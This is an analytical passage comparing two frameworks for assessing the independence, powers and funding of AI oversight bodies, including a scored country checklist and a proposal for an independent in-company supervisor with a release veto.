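Prabhakar and colleagues designed their framework to assess countries' AI policies, with each item scored from 1 to 5. On the "Independence and Authority" item, an oversight body gets 1 if it has neither specified independence nor distinct legal authority. To get 5, it needs strong structural or statutory independence and broad powers to investigate, make rules and enforce them. A separate item covers money and expertise.

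The five steps can capture partial protection, such as the limits on the Irish minister's directions, better than a "yes" or "no". But the item combines independence with power, a mistake that Hanretty and Koop warn against. An office that only tests and reports could not get a 5, even if nobody could dismiss its head or delay its reports. The European AI Office can impose large fines but sits inside a directorate that promotes AI, and a single number would not show this difference.

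Independence also counts for little in a country's total score. Under the default weights, this item contributes about 0.8 percent, although other items cover related subjects such as independent audits. A country could score well even if its ministers control its oversight body. Prabhakar and colleagues advise readers to start with the detailed results and say their framework assesses policy documents, not enforcement.

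Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a supervisor that works inside an AI company but does not depend on it. Their test is "who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the pension", which corresponds to the checklist's questions about dismissal and money. They also borrow a standard from NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks software that could endanger astronauts. The checklist covers the managers and the budget fairly well, but it covers the team's freedom to choose its own tests only through the ban on outside instructions.

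They also want the supervisor to be able to stop certain actions, such as releasing a model above a set capability level. Many government testing offices would not meet that requirement. Whether such an office should have a veto and whether it can speak freely are separate questions, and combining them in one score would make both harder to answer.

Neither paper has tested its criteria against what oversight bodies do. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that the theories they draw on do not establish that their measures would work, and they disclose that three of them develop tools for this kind of review. But their demand for evidence that someone has used or tested a power would improve the checklist. For every "yes", an auditor could ask when the unit last relied on that protection. An algorithm office might give the date it published a finding over the commissioner's objection. If the office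 has never needed the protection, it may still be sound, but it is untested.
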